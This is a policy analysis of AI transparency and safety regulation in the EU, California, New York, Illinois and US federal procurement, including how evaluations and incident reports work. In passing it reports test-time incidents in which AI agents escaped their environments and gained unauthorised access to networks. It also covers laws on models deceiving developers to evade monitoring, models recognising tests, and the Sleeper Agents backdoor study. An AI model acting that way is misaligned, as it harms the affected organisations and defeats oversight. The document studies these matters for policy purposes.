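The Model Report is the most demanding of the three. Under Measure 7.3, it must include all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, how the company ran and scored each test, and how much access the evaluators had. The company must also describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. For its most capable models, the company generally sends an updated report at least every six months.

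The company must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can interpret the results for itself. Five samples are unlikely to reveal rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of test runs, the chance that *n* random samples include at least one case is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Five samples would include a case about 34% of the time at a rate of 8%, but only 5% of the time at a rate of 1%. At the lower rate, the AI Office would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing a case. The Office can ask for more samples, and the company must hand over any individual test run that materially affects how people understand a risk, though the company first decides which runs qualify.

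Interpretability results could also be included in the report. The glossary defines a model evaluation broadly, as a technique for assessing systemic risk, so a company that examined activations to look for deception would probably have to report what it found. The rule gives the AI Office useful information about companies that do this research, but it may slightly discourage a company from starting, since without the research it would have no such results to report.

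Measure 10.1 requires a "detailed description of the model's architecture", while the transparency form asks for 20 words. The detailed description would explain how the developer arranged the network's layers, but not what the layers learned to do in training. The developer keeps this documentation for at least ten years after release.

The public receives the least information. Under Measure 10.2, a company publishes summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information or details that would help people get around its safeguards. Many developers publish system cards anyway, which contain some of the same information.

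### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers had to meet the Act's rules for general-purpose models from August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the rules took effect, enforcement starts a year later.

The AI Office can now demand information, require changes, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes informal technical discussions with developers as its preferred first step.

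The AI Office can also get access to a model to evaluate it, including its source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Source code is usually enough to work out why an ordinary program did something. But a language model's source code mainly sets out how to run the network, while the model's behaviour depends on billions of learned weights. An evaluator who wanted to find a circuit would need the weights as well.

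The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties.

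OpenAI and Anthropic have since faced closer scrutiny. During testing in the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has said the Commission's requests to developers cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

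In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the two companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A good answer to the last question would need evidence about the models as well as about the companies' procedures. For example, a developer could supply results from hint experiments on successive models to show whether their reasoning had become less faithful.

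Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, describes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. The Code may weaken a defence based on this exemption, because both companies signed it and it commits them to managing risks throughout a model's life, including during development. The companies could argue that a voluntary code cannot extend the law it was written to implement.

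## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to many of the same developers as the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. It makes developers publish more of their evidence than the Code does, under which most of it goes to a regulator in confidence. It also lets the state seek penalties from large developers that don't follow what they publish. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and described it as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since adopted very similar laws.

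The Act's list of definitions doesn't include "transparency" or "safety", so a reader has to infer from the Act's duties what the two words require.

### What developers must publish and report

SB 53, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The sample model in the EU's transparency form uses less than a quarter of that amount. The most demanding duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

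A large developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and the risks from models it uses only internally. The Act doesn't set the thresholds or specify the safeguards. Since a developer only has to describe its approach, it could presumably write that it seldom uses outside assessors. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

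A developer must publish a "transparency report" with each new frontier model it releases. The report must include the developer's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report if it contains this information.

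Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. There are four kinds:

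- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Deception by a model counts as a safety incident even if nobody is hurt, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it. California's public records law doesn't apply to incident reports or to the assessments of internal use.

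Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 53 doesn't require them to send the unredacted text to anyone, whereas the GDPR ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires companies to show claimed trade secrets to an authority or a court.

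SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, while the EU can fine developers up to 3% of turnover. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The Act sets no civil penalty for smaller frontier developers, even though they have to publish transparency reports and report incidents.

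### What the Act requires about a model's internals

The words "interpretability" and "explainability" don't appear in SB 53. The verb "align" appears twice, once about incentives and once about matching federal definitions. No provision requires a developer to understand how its model produces an output or to explain it to anyone.

The Act accurately defines model weights as helping determine "how inputs are transformed into outputs", but its requirements for them concern only security. A large developer must describe how it secures unreleased weights, and any frontier developer must report tampering or theft that results in death or injury.

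A developer could still make examining a model's internals a legal duty by committing to it in its own framework. If a large developer promised to examine its models' activations for signs of deception before each release, skipping the examination would violate SB 53, which requires large developers to comply with their frameworks. The developer could drop the promise if it published the revised framework and a justification on time.

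The duty to report deception might also give developers a reason to examine their models' internals, since a deceptive model's outputs can seem normal. But the 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident, and SB 53 doesn't specify how thoroughly developers must look for incidents.

### Which harms count as catastrophic

SB 53's idea of safety depends mostly on its definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

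- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, and from lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. Some invented cases show where the boundary lies:

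| Event | Would it count? |
|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a biological weapon that kills 60 people | Yes |
| An unsupervised agent does $1.2 billion of damage in one cyberattack | Yes |
| A human hacker directs a model through the same attack | Probably not, because a person supervised it |
| Unsupervised agents run 1,000 unrelated scams that steal $2 million each | Probably not, because there was no single incident |
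| A CV-screening tool unfairly rejects thousands of women | No, because it caused no deaths, injuries or property damage |

SB 53 requires a plan only for damage by an unsupervised agent, even though a hacker could do the same damage with the same model. Many safeguards would probably help against both.

This is much narrower than NIST's definition of "safe", and the definition in the draft European logging standard is broader still. Harding and Kirk-Giannini found that AI safety researchers often use the word in a similar way to California, so the state didn't invent the narrow meaning.

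The legislators also seem to have understood that publishing documents doesn't make a model safe. In SB 53's findings, they write that they intend to create more transparency, but that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", though the Act imposes no general duty to do so.

### What changed after SB 1047

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have created such a duty. State senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, introduced it in 2024 as the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, according to the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025).

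SB 1047 would also have required documents, including a written safety protocol, but the protocol had to meet a standard that the developer didn't set. An early version required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause critical harm. Legislators softened this to a duty to take reasonable care, but kept a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers would also have needed a way to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, an annual outside audit.

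Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can help with a biological weapon, and that one attempt in 20 gets past its safeguards. Under SB 1047, the developer could release the model only if the remaining risk was reasonable, and a court could disagree with its judgement. SB 53 would let the developer release the model if its own framework allowed it and it truthfully summarised the assessment, perhaps with redactions. Other laws might still apply.

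Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. At the end of his veto message, quoted in a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, he called for rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened a group of experts, who recommended a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Wiener rewrote SB 53 around that approach. The Assembly's analysts said the rewritten bill treated transparency as "the means of ensuring safety and accountability".

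SB 1047 would have regulated the risk a developer could take, while SB 53 mostly regulates what a developer writes about the risk and whether it does what it wrote. Supporters saw this change as a response to uncertainty about how to measure AI risks, while critics gave more weight to lobbying. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that pressure from the technology industry had weakened the law and that legislators had traded away provisions on safety and liability. Both explanations could be true, since a company that wants to avoid liability can also be right that the tests are immature.

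### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in 2025 banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments signed in March 2026 brought the law closer to California's.

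Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, whose definitions and thresholds closely match those of the California and New York laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The three laws impose largely the same duties, though California's title uses the word "transparency" and the other two use "safety".

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, finds that all three states built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The main differences are in deadlines and enforcement:

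| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforcement | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new state office | Attorney General |
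| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes, from January 2028 |

The original text of New York's law allowed penalties of up to $10 million, and $30 million for later violations, ten times the figures Hochul later announced, according to Mondaq. The state also narrowed the incidents that developers must report. The original list included any "unauthorized use" of a model. The amended definition, reproduced in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, matches California's wording on loss of control and deception.

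The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the Act. It might specify how detailed a framework or an incident report must be. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions of who is covered, and the legislature would have to adopt them.

Illinois's audit is the biggest addition. Auditors will assess whether developers comply with the law, and developers will have to publish redacted versions of the reports, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. In June, Fortune (2026) described the auditor's task as checking whether developers follow their own policies. An audit of that kind, like an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, would do little about a company that never promised to run a particular test. None of the additions that law firms have highlighted in either state concerns a model's internal computation.

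OpenAI has endorsed the three laws and wants Congress to base a federal law on them. Its support could mean that the laws' common template is workable, or that it requires little that OpenAI wasn't already doing.

### The first year of SB 53

Developers publish their frameworks on their own websites, and SB 53 sets up no central register, so California has no official list of them. Most of the largest developers had published frameworks before the Act, as its findings state. For them, the main change was that they could now face a penalty for breaking a published promise.

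The public has also learned little from the incident reports, which are confidential. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report anonymised, aggregated information about them to the legislature and the governor each year. The Attorney General must produce a similar report on warnings from whistleblowers.

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that the dispute was about a sentence in OpenAI's framework. The framework required special safeguards against behaviour such as deception and sabotage for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had put the model in that category, and the Midas Project said the safeguards seemed to be missing. The two sides read the condition differently:

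- Midas Project: high cybersecurity risk → safeguards required
- OpenAI: high cybersecurity risk **and** long-range autonomy → safeguards required.

OpenAI rejected the accusation but called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. If the Midas Project's reading is right, good faith might not be a defence, because the good-faith exemption covers misleading statements, not failures to follow a framework. But a court would first have to decide what OpenAI had promised. No public penalty appears to have followed.

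A more serious test came in July, when the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face gained access to several computer networks in a breach that lasted for days, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Pennsylvania and 14 other states demanded "transparency" from OpenAI, by which they meant answers about this incident.

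Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California concluded OpenAI hadn't been required to report the attack under SB 53. The Act's wording makes this conclusion easy to understand. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion. The rule on deception could have applied only if the agent had deceived OpenAI itself to get around the company's controls, in a way that demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

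Wiener said Newsom had made a mistake in choosing the narrower law. SB 1047 might well have required a report, because its definition of an incident included a model acting autonomously, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Lawyers could still have argued about whether the attack increased that risk.

The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI in late September. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company in mid-November, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

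Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of being a public nuisance and of making deceptive safety claims. Public nuisance is a legal doctrine, much older than the frontier AI laws, that lets a state act against conduct that endangers the community. The nuisance claim concerns OpenAI's conduct as well as its disclosures, and in that respect it resembles SB 1047 more than SB 53. SB 53 allows such cases because its duties add to those under other laws.

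### Trust but verify

The best case for SB 53 is that legislators need evidence before they can write better rules. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, described the problem as an "evidence dilemma". If governments regulate too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management because they have most of the technical expertise. It requires them to disclose the evidence, which public bodies are supposed to verify. Legislators can then draw on what everyone has learned when they write later laws.

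Bailey takes a similar view in the AEI report, which calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A law that required particular tests in 2025 might now require companies to keep running tests that models have learned to recognise. Disclosure can also help legislators compare companies and ask, for example, why one developer publishes a threshold for stopping a release while another publishes only general principles.

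Ziosi and colleagues have ties to the law they discuss. One of the report's writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the working group that recommended "trust but verify" and now works at Anthropic. Another now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. Their experience gives them a good understanding of the law, but they may also be inclined to see it as a promising start.

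Even so, they want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face attack supports the second request because it was one of the year's most important examples of AI risks, and a law meant to gather evidence of those risks did not require a report of it.

SB 53 also provides fairly weak means of verifying what developers publish. The Act protects employees who report dangers from catastrophic risks and lets the Attorney General sue, but it gives no agency a right to test a model or examine its weights. An official who doubted a developer's published results would have to rely on a whistleblower, an outside researcher or the state's general investigative powers.

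Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, objects to the "trust" half. It accepts that developers' expertise should inform the rules, but argues that those who might benefit from weak oversight "cannot write the rules that bind them". In August, ARI (2026) proposed a federal law and warned that without outside assurance, frontier safety would rest on "developer-made promises". Under its proposal, accredited private firms could do some of the checking, but only the government could impose binding consequences.

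The objection is strongest when two companies make different promises. Suppose one developer commits in its framework to running five specific tests for deception before every release, while another commits only to "consider appropriate evaluations". If the first runs four tests and the second runs one, only the first has clearly broken its framework. It faces a penalty despite doing more safety work than its competitor, and its lawyers may suggest vaguer wording next year. SB 53 would then make frameworks less informative, which would also undermine the Carnegie argument, because vague documents are poor evidence for later rules.

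Developers also face some pressure to be specific. Frameworks are public, so journalists and customers can criticise a vague one, and a developer has to justify any material change. Business customers may also ask for more detail. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, advises employers to ask AI vendors whether they comply with SB 53, and expects vendors to repeat the law's disclosures in their own system cards and contracts. But if customers ask only whether a vendor complies, a developer with a vague framework can truthfully answer yes.

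## US federal purchasing rules and the change from safety to security

The US federal government buys a lot of AI, so it can use its contracts to demand information that no federal statute requires developers to disclose. Its purchasing rules treat transparency as a list of documents. On the day the president signed the order behind those rules, the White House published a plan that described understanding the inner workings of frontier models as an unsolved research problem.

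### From the White House to a developer's files

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It requires agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Truth-seeking means that a model should give accurate answers and admit uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means that it should not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and that its developer should not intentionally encode partisan judgments unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

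An order like this binds agencies, not companies, and reaches a developer in four steps:

1. The president orders agencies to apply the principles and tells the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to write guidance.
2. OMB issues a memo that tells agencies what their contracts must cover.
3. An agency's contracting officer puts a clause in the contract. Many agencies buy through the General Services Administration (GSA), which writes standard wording.
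4. The vendor signs, and asks the developer for any documents it doesn't already have.

A law review article, *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), calls such memos "intermediate instruments" because they turn broad principles into procedures. The contract makes those procedures enforceable. OMB tells agencies to label the requirements as material to payment, which makes it easier to end the contract if a vendor refuses to fix a violation. The vendor may then have to pay for removing the model.

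The fourth step can easily fail, because many vendors resell or build on another company's model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal suppliers, complained in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that such vendors can't force a developer to disclose anything. OMB accepts that the information available will depend partly on the developer's willingness to help.

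The main documents had this status in early December 2026:

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14319 (July 2025) | The two principles | In force |
| OMB memo M-25-21 (April 2025) | How agencies use AI | In force |
| OMB memo M-25-22 (April 2025) | How agencies buy AI | In force |
| OMB memo M-26-04 (December 2025) | How contracts apply the two principles | In force until 11 December 2027, unless OMB extends it |
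| GSA clause 552.239-7001 (September 2026) | Standard contract terms for language models | In force since 19 October 2026; formal rulemaking still to come |

The GSA clause went through drafts in March and June, and its legal form is still temporary. GSA issued it as a "class deviation" and instructed its own buyers to follow it in place of the ordinary regulation (GSA, 2026). Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that contracting officers can also add it to existing contracts. The clause applies when the government buys a language model or a product in which one is a material feature, but not when a contractor only uses a chatbot internally, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

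The two April memos are broader. M-25-21 requires agencies to have an AI strategy, a chief AI officer and risk management for "high-impact" uses, as summarised in AGORA's *Memo 25-21*. Agencies must test systems for those uses before deploying them. An agency that can't see the underlying code, model or data can query the system and observe the outputs, or send the vendor test data and receive the results. M-25-22 adds purchasing rules, such as who may use government data and how to avoid depending on one vendor. Both memos therefore allow for buyers who have only black-box access.

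### What a vendor hands over

The order lets vendors be "transparent about ideological judgments" by disclosing documents such as a model's specifications, evaluations or system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). It also directs OMB to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose model weights.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which is memo M-26-04, turned this into two levels of "LLM transparency". Agencies must always request the items in the first part of this table, and may request more if their planned use calls for it:

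| Level | Item | What could satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Acceptable use policy | The developer's list of permitted and forbidden uses |
| Minimum | Model, system or data card | A summary of training, risks, safeguards and benchmark scores |
| Minimum | Resources for users | A tutorial or developer guide |
| Minimum | A way to give feedback | An email inbox for reporting biased answers |
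| Enhanced | Training and configuration | System prompts, the types of output that filters block, and steps taken to make answers factual |
| Enhanced | Evaluations | Results and methods of bias tests |
| Enhanced | Controls for the agency | Adjustable filters, or a feature that makes the model cite sources |
| Enhanced | Changes by a reseller | Extra prompts, filters or fine-tuning |

A large developer probably has all four minimum items on its website already, so an agency could meet its duty to request them without learning anything that isn't public. Two of the four, the tutorial and the inbox, provide little information about the model. They help people use a product and complain about it, which is worthwhile but isn't transparency in Lipton's sense.

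The enhanced level is more informative. A system prompt can directly affect a model's answers, and an agency that reads one may find an instruction it objects to. But the prompt describes what the developer told the model to do, and the model may not follow it.

In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies must modify those contracts before extending them, but only "to the extent practicable".

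Asking for so little is defensible. Few agencies have staff who could analyse a model's weights, and each extra copy would increase the risk of theft. Detailed demands could also exclude small resellers.

### Whether any rule asks how a model reaches its outputs

None of these documents requires a mechanistic explanation. The March draft of GSA's clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came closest. It would have let the government ask for documentation of a system's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters", but vendors could have answered with existing commercial documentation, so a system card might have been enough.

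The same draft went further for systems that reason, search for information or act as agents. These would have had to summarise the steps between input and output. Suppose a veterans' agency uses a chatbot to answer questions about benefits, and a veteran asks whether a part-time job would affect a disability payment. A summary with the draft's three required parts might read:

- **Steps and decision points:** identified the type of payment, looked up the income rules, drafted an answer
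- **Choice of model:** sent the question to the larger of two models because it involved several rules
- **Sources:** two pages of the agency's website, with links and the relevant passages

An agency could check the sources and catch many ordinary mistakes, such as the chatbot using an outdated page. But the summary would not show how the model got from those pages to its answer, and the model could have ignored one of them. The summary might also be a shortened version of a chain of thought that may itself not faithfully reflect the model's computation.

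At a listening session on the June draft, which Alston Privacy summarised, a commenter warned that summaries of reasoning could give a false sense of security and said the full reasoning would be preferable. By contrast, the suppliers' association told GSA that most contractors couldn't compel a developer to disclose intermediate steps. In its report on the final clause, FedScoop doesn't say whether the duty to disclose these steps survived. GSA does not plan to publish a line-by-line comparison, so vendors shouldn't rely on summaries of the drafts.

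The June draft did not require contractors to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) attributes this protection to industry concerns. The protection would have made it difficult for an agency to insist on an independent study of a closed model's activations.

The final clause also defines a "fully open model" as one whose architecture, parameters, code and datasets are available for public inspection, and an "open-weight model" as one that publishes its parameters but not its training code and data. Contractors don't have to pass the clause's foreign-control requirements on to fully open models, but this exception doesn't cover open-weight models. An interpretability researcher would divide models differently, because activation patching needs the weights but not the training data. GSA has good reason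 to care about the data, since it could help investigators find out whether somebody tampered with a model.

### Testing for bias and "safety"

The order's neutrality principle depends on what a developer intended, which is hard to establish from outputs. OMB's example of a bias test uses pairs of prompts on political topics. A vendor might write 200 pairs of requests that differ only in the party of the politician they mention. If the model refused 30 requests about one party and 10 about the other, then

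gap in refusals = 30/200 − 10/200 = 15% − 5% = 10 percentage points.

The gap might come from an instruction in the system prompt, a badly designed filter, the preferences of the people who rated answers during training, or the text the model learned from. Only some of these would involve an intentional judgment by the developer. An agency could read the system prompt to check for such an instruction. Experiments on the model's internals might show where it processes the politician's party and whether this information causes the refusals, but even a complete circuit would not show what anyone at the company intended.

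The final GSA clause mostly avoids this problem. According to Will, it drops the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments and instead requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity when users want facts. A vendor can document its efforts more easily than it can prove neutrality. It is unclear whether the clause alone now satisfies OMB's memo, which still requires agencies to address both principles in their contracts.

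The government can also run its own automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content", and any other factors it chooses. It can suspend a model at any time. In such a test, "safety" would mean whatever the government's benchmark measures. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) points out that the June draft let the government keep its benchmarks and methods secret. Secrecy stops vendors from training a model on the test questions, but it also stops them from knowing what they have to achieve. Commenters asked GSA to use published standards instead, such as ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's guidance. One also warned that models may recognise tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, and secret questions don't prevent that.

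Vendors must also tell the government within seven days if a material change substantially weakens a model's "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints" or makes the model more biased or less truthful. This is one of the clause's more useful requirements, because an agency might otherwise not know that a model it approved had changed. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy the clause's combination of notice, access to the replacement model and testing by the buyer.

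### The same government as a funder of research

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on the day Trump signed the order. The Plan says that the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood, and that experts often can't explain why a language model produced a particular output. It warns that this makes models hard to predict, and therefore hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake.

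As a remedy, the Plan recommends a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder. Here "interpretability" has its research meaning, since a better user guide would not address the problem the Plan describes. The Plan also recommends that the government buy frontier models only from developers that keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". It therefore uses the research meaning for grants, but its recommendation on purchases leads to the documentary meaning.

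The two approaches can be compatible. The case against writing immature techniques into the EU's Code of Practice also applies to contracts, so it makes sense to fund the research before writing requirements into them. But neither the Plan nor the later rules specify how or when research results should become purchasing requirements. A vendor that developed a reliable test for hidden behaviour would gain no clear advantage under OMB's lists, although an agency could choose to reward it when comparing bids.

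### What happened to the safety institutes

Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when "safety" was the usual word for government work on frontier models. Both governments removed the word from their institute's name in 2025.

The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change, but it gained a new team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office.

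The institute's later work mostly supports Kyle. In July 2025 it launched an international fund of about £15 million for alignment research. Its December 2026 report on models that solve hard problems without visible reasoning is about whether people can oversee AI systems, which alignment researchers would call a safety question. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* defines security as concerning deliberate attacks, and by that definition much of this research would belong under the institute's old name. The change mattered more for bias, which the government explicitly ruled out as a focus.

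The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that CAISI would help American companies innovate. Its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers, testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, assessing foreign models, and opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

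The US change went further than the British one. Three months before the renaming, Wired reported that new instructions to the institute's research partners had removed references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and made reducing ideological bias a priority. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek that covered performance, security flaws and Chinese Communist Party narratives. The old institute had also tested models, including for dangerous capabilities, so model testing continued after the renaming.

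Some alignment research also continued under the new vocabulary. When CAISI asked for comments on the security of AI agents in January 2026, it included models that pursue misaligned objectives among the risks. A safety researcher who wants funding from either institute may therefore be able to describe much the same research as security, at least if it concerns dangerous capabilities or loss of control. Research on unfair hiring tools would be harder to describe that way.

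M-25-21 made a comparable change to the rules for agencies. It merged the "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI categories from the Biden administration's 2024 memo into a single "high-impact" category. The new definition keeps much of the old safety category's content, including significant effects on safety.

### The vendor as a security risk

In 2026 the Pentagon treated a developer's influence over its own model as a security matter. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). Laws on supply-chain risk let the government exclude suppliers whose products someone might sabotage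 or manipulate.

Anthropic challenged two parallel designations, made under different laws, and the courts disagreed:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | A federal court in California finds one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court upholds the other by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

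The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The law in the California case defines the risk by what an "adversary" might do, while the law before the appeals court refers to "any person". An American company with a policy disagreement fits the second definition more easily.

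*Sleeper Agents* (2024) supports the technical worry. Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A military customer could test such a model thoroughly in 2023 and find nothing wrong. The documents on OMB's lists would not help much, because a dishonest vendor could leave the behaviour out of its system card. OMB's memo also exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable.

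But every developer that trains and updates a model has this kind of influence, including those the Pentagon still buys from, so influence alone can't explain why it singled out Anthropic. Anthropic stood out in this dispute because it openly asked for limits. A vendor that planned to sabotage a model would have little reason to announce its objections first. The California court held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech.

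Alignment researchers see a developer's ability to make a model refuse harmful requests as a large part of what makes it safe, while the Pentagon sees that a private company could use this ability to stop a military system from doing what its commander wants. Better interpretability could reduce the disagreement over hidden sabotage if outsiders could one day check a model for it, but it would not settle who should decide what the model refuses.

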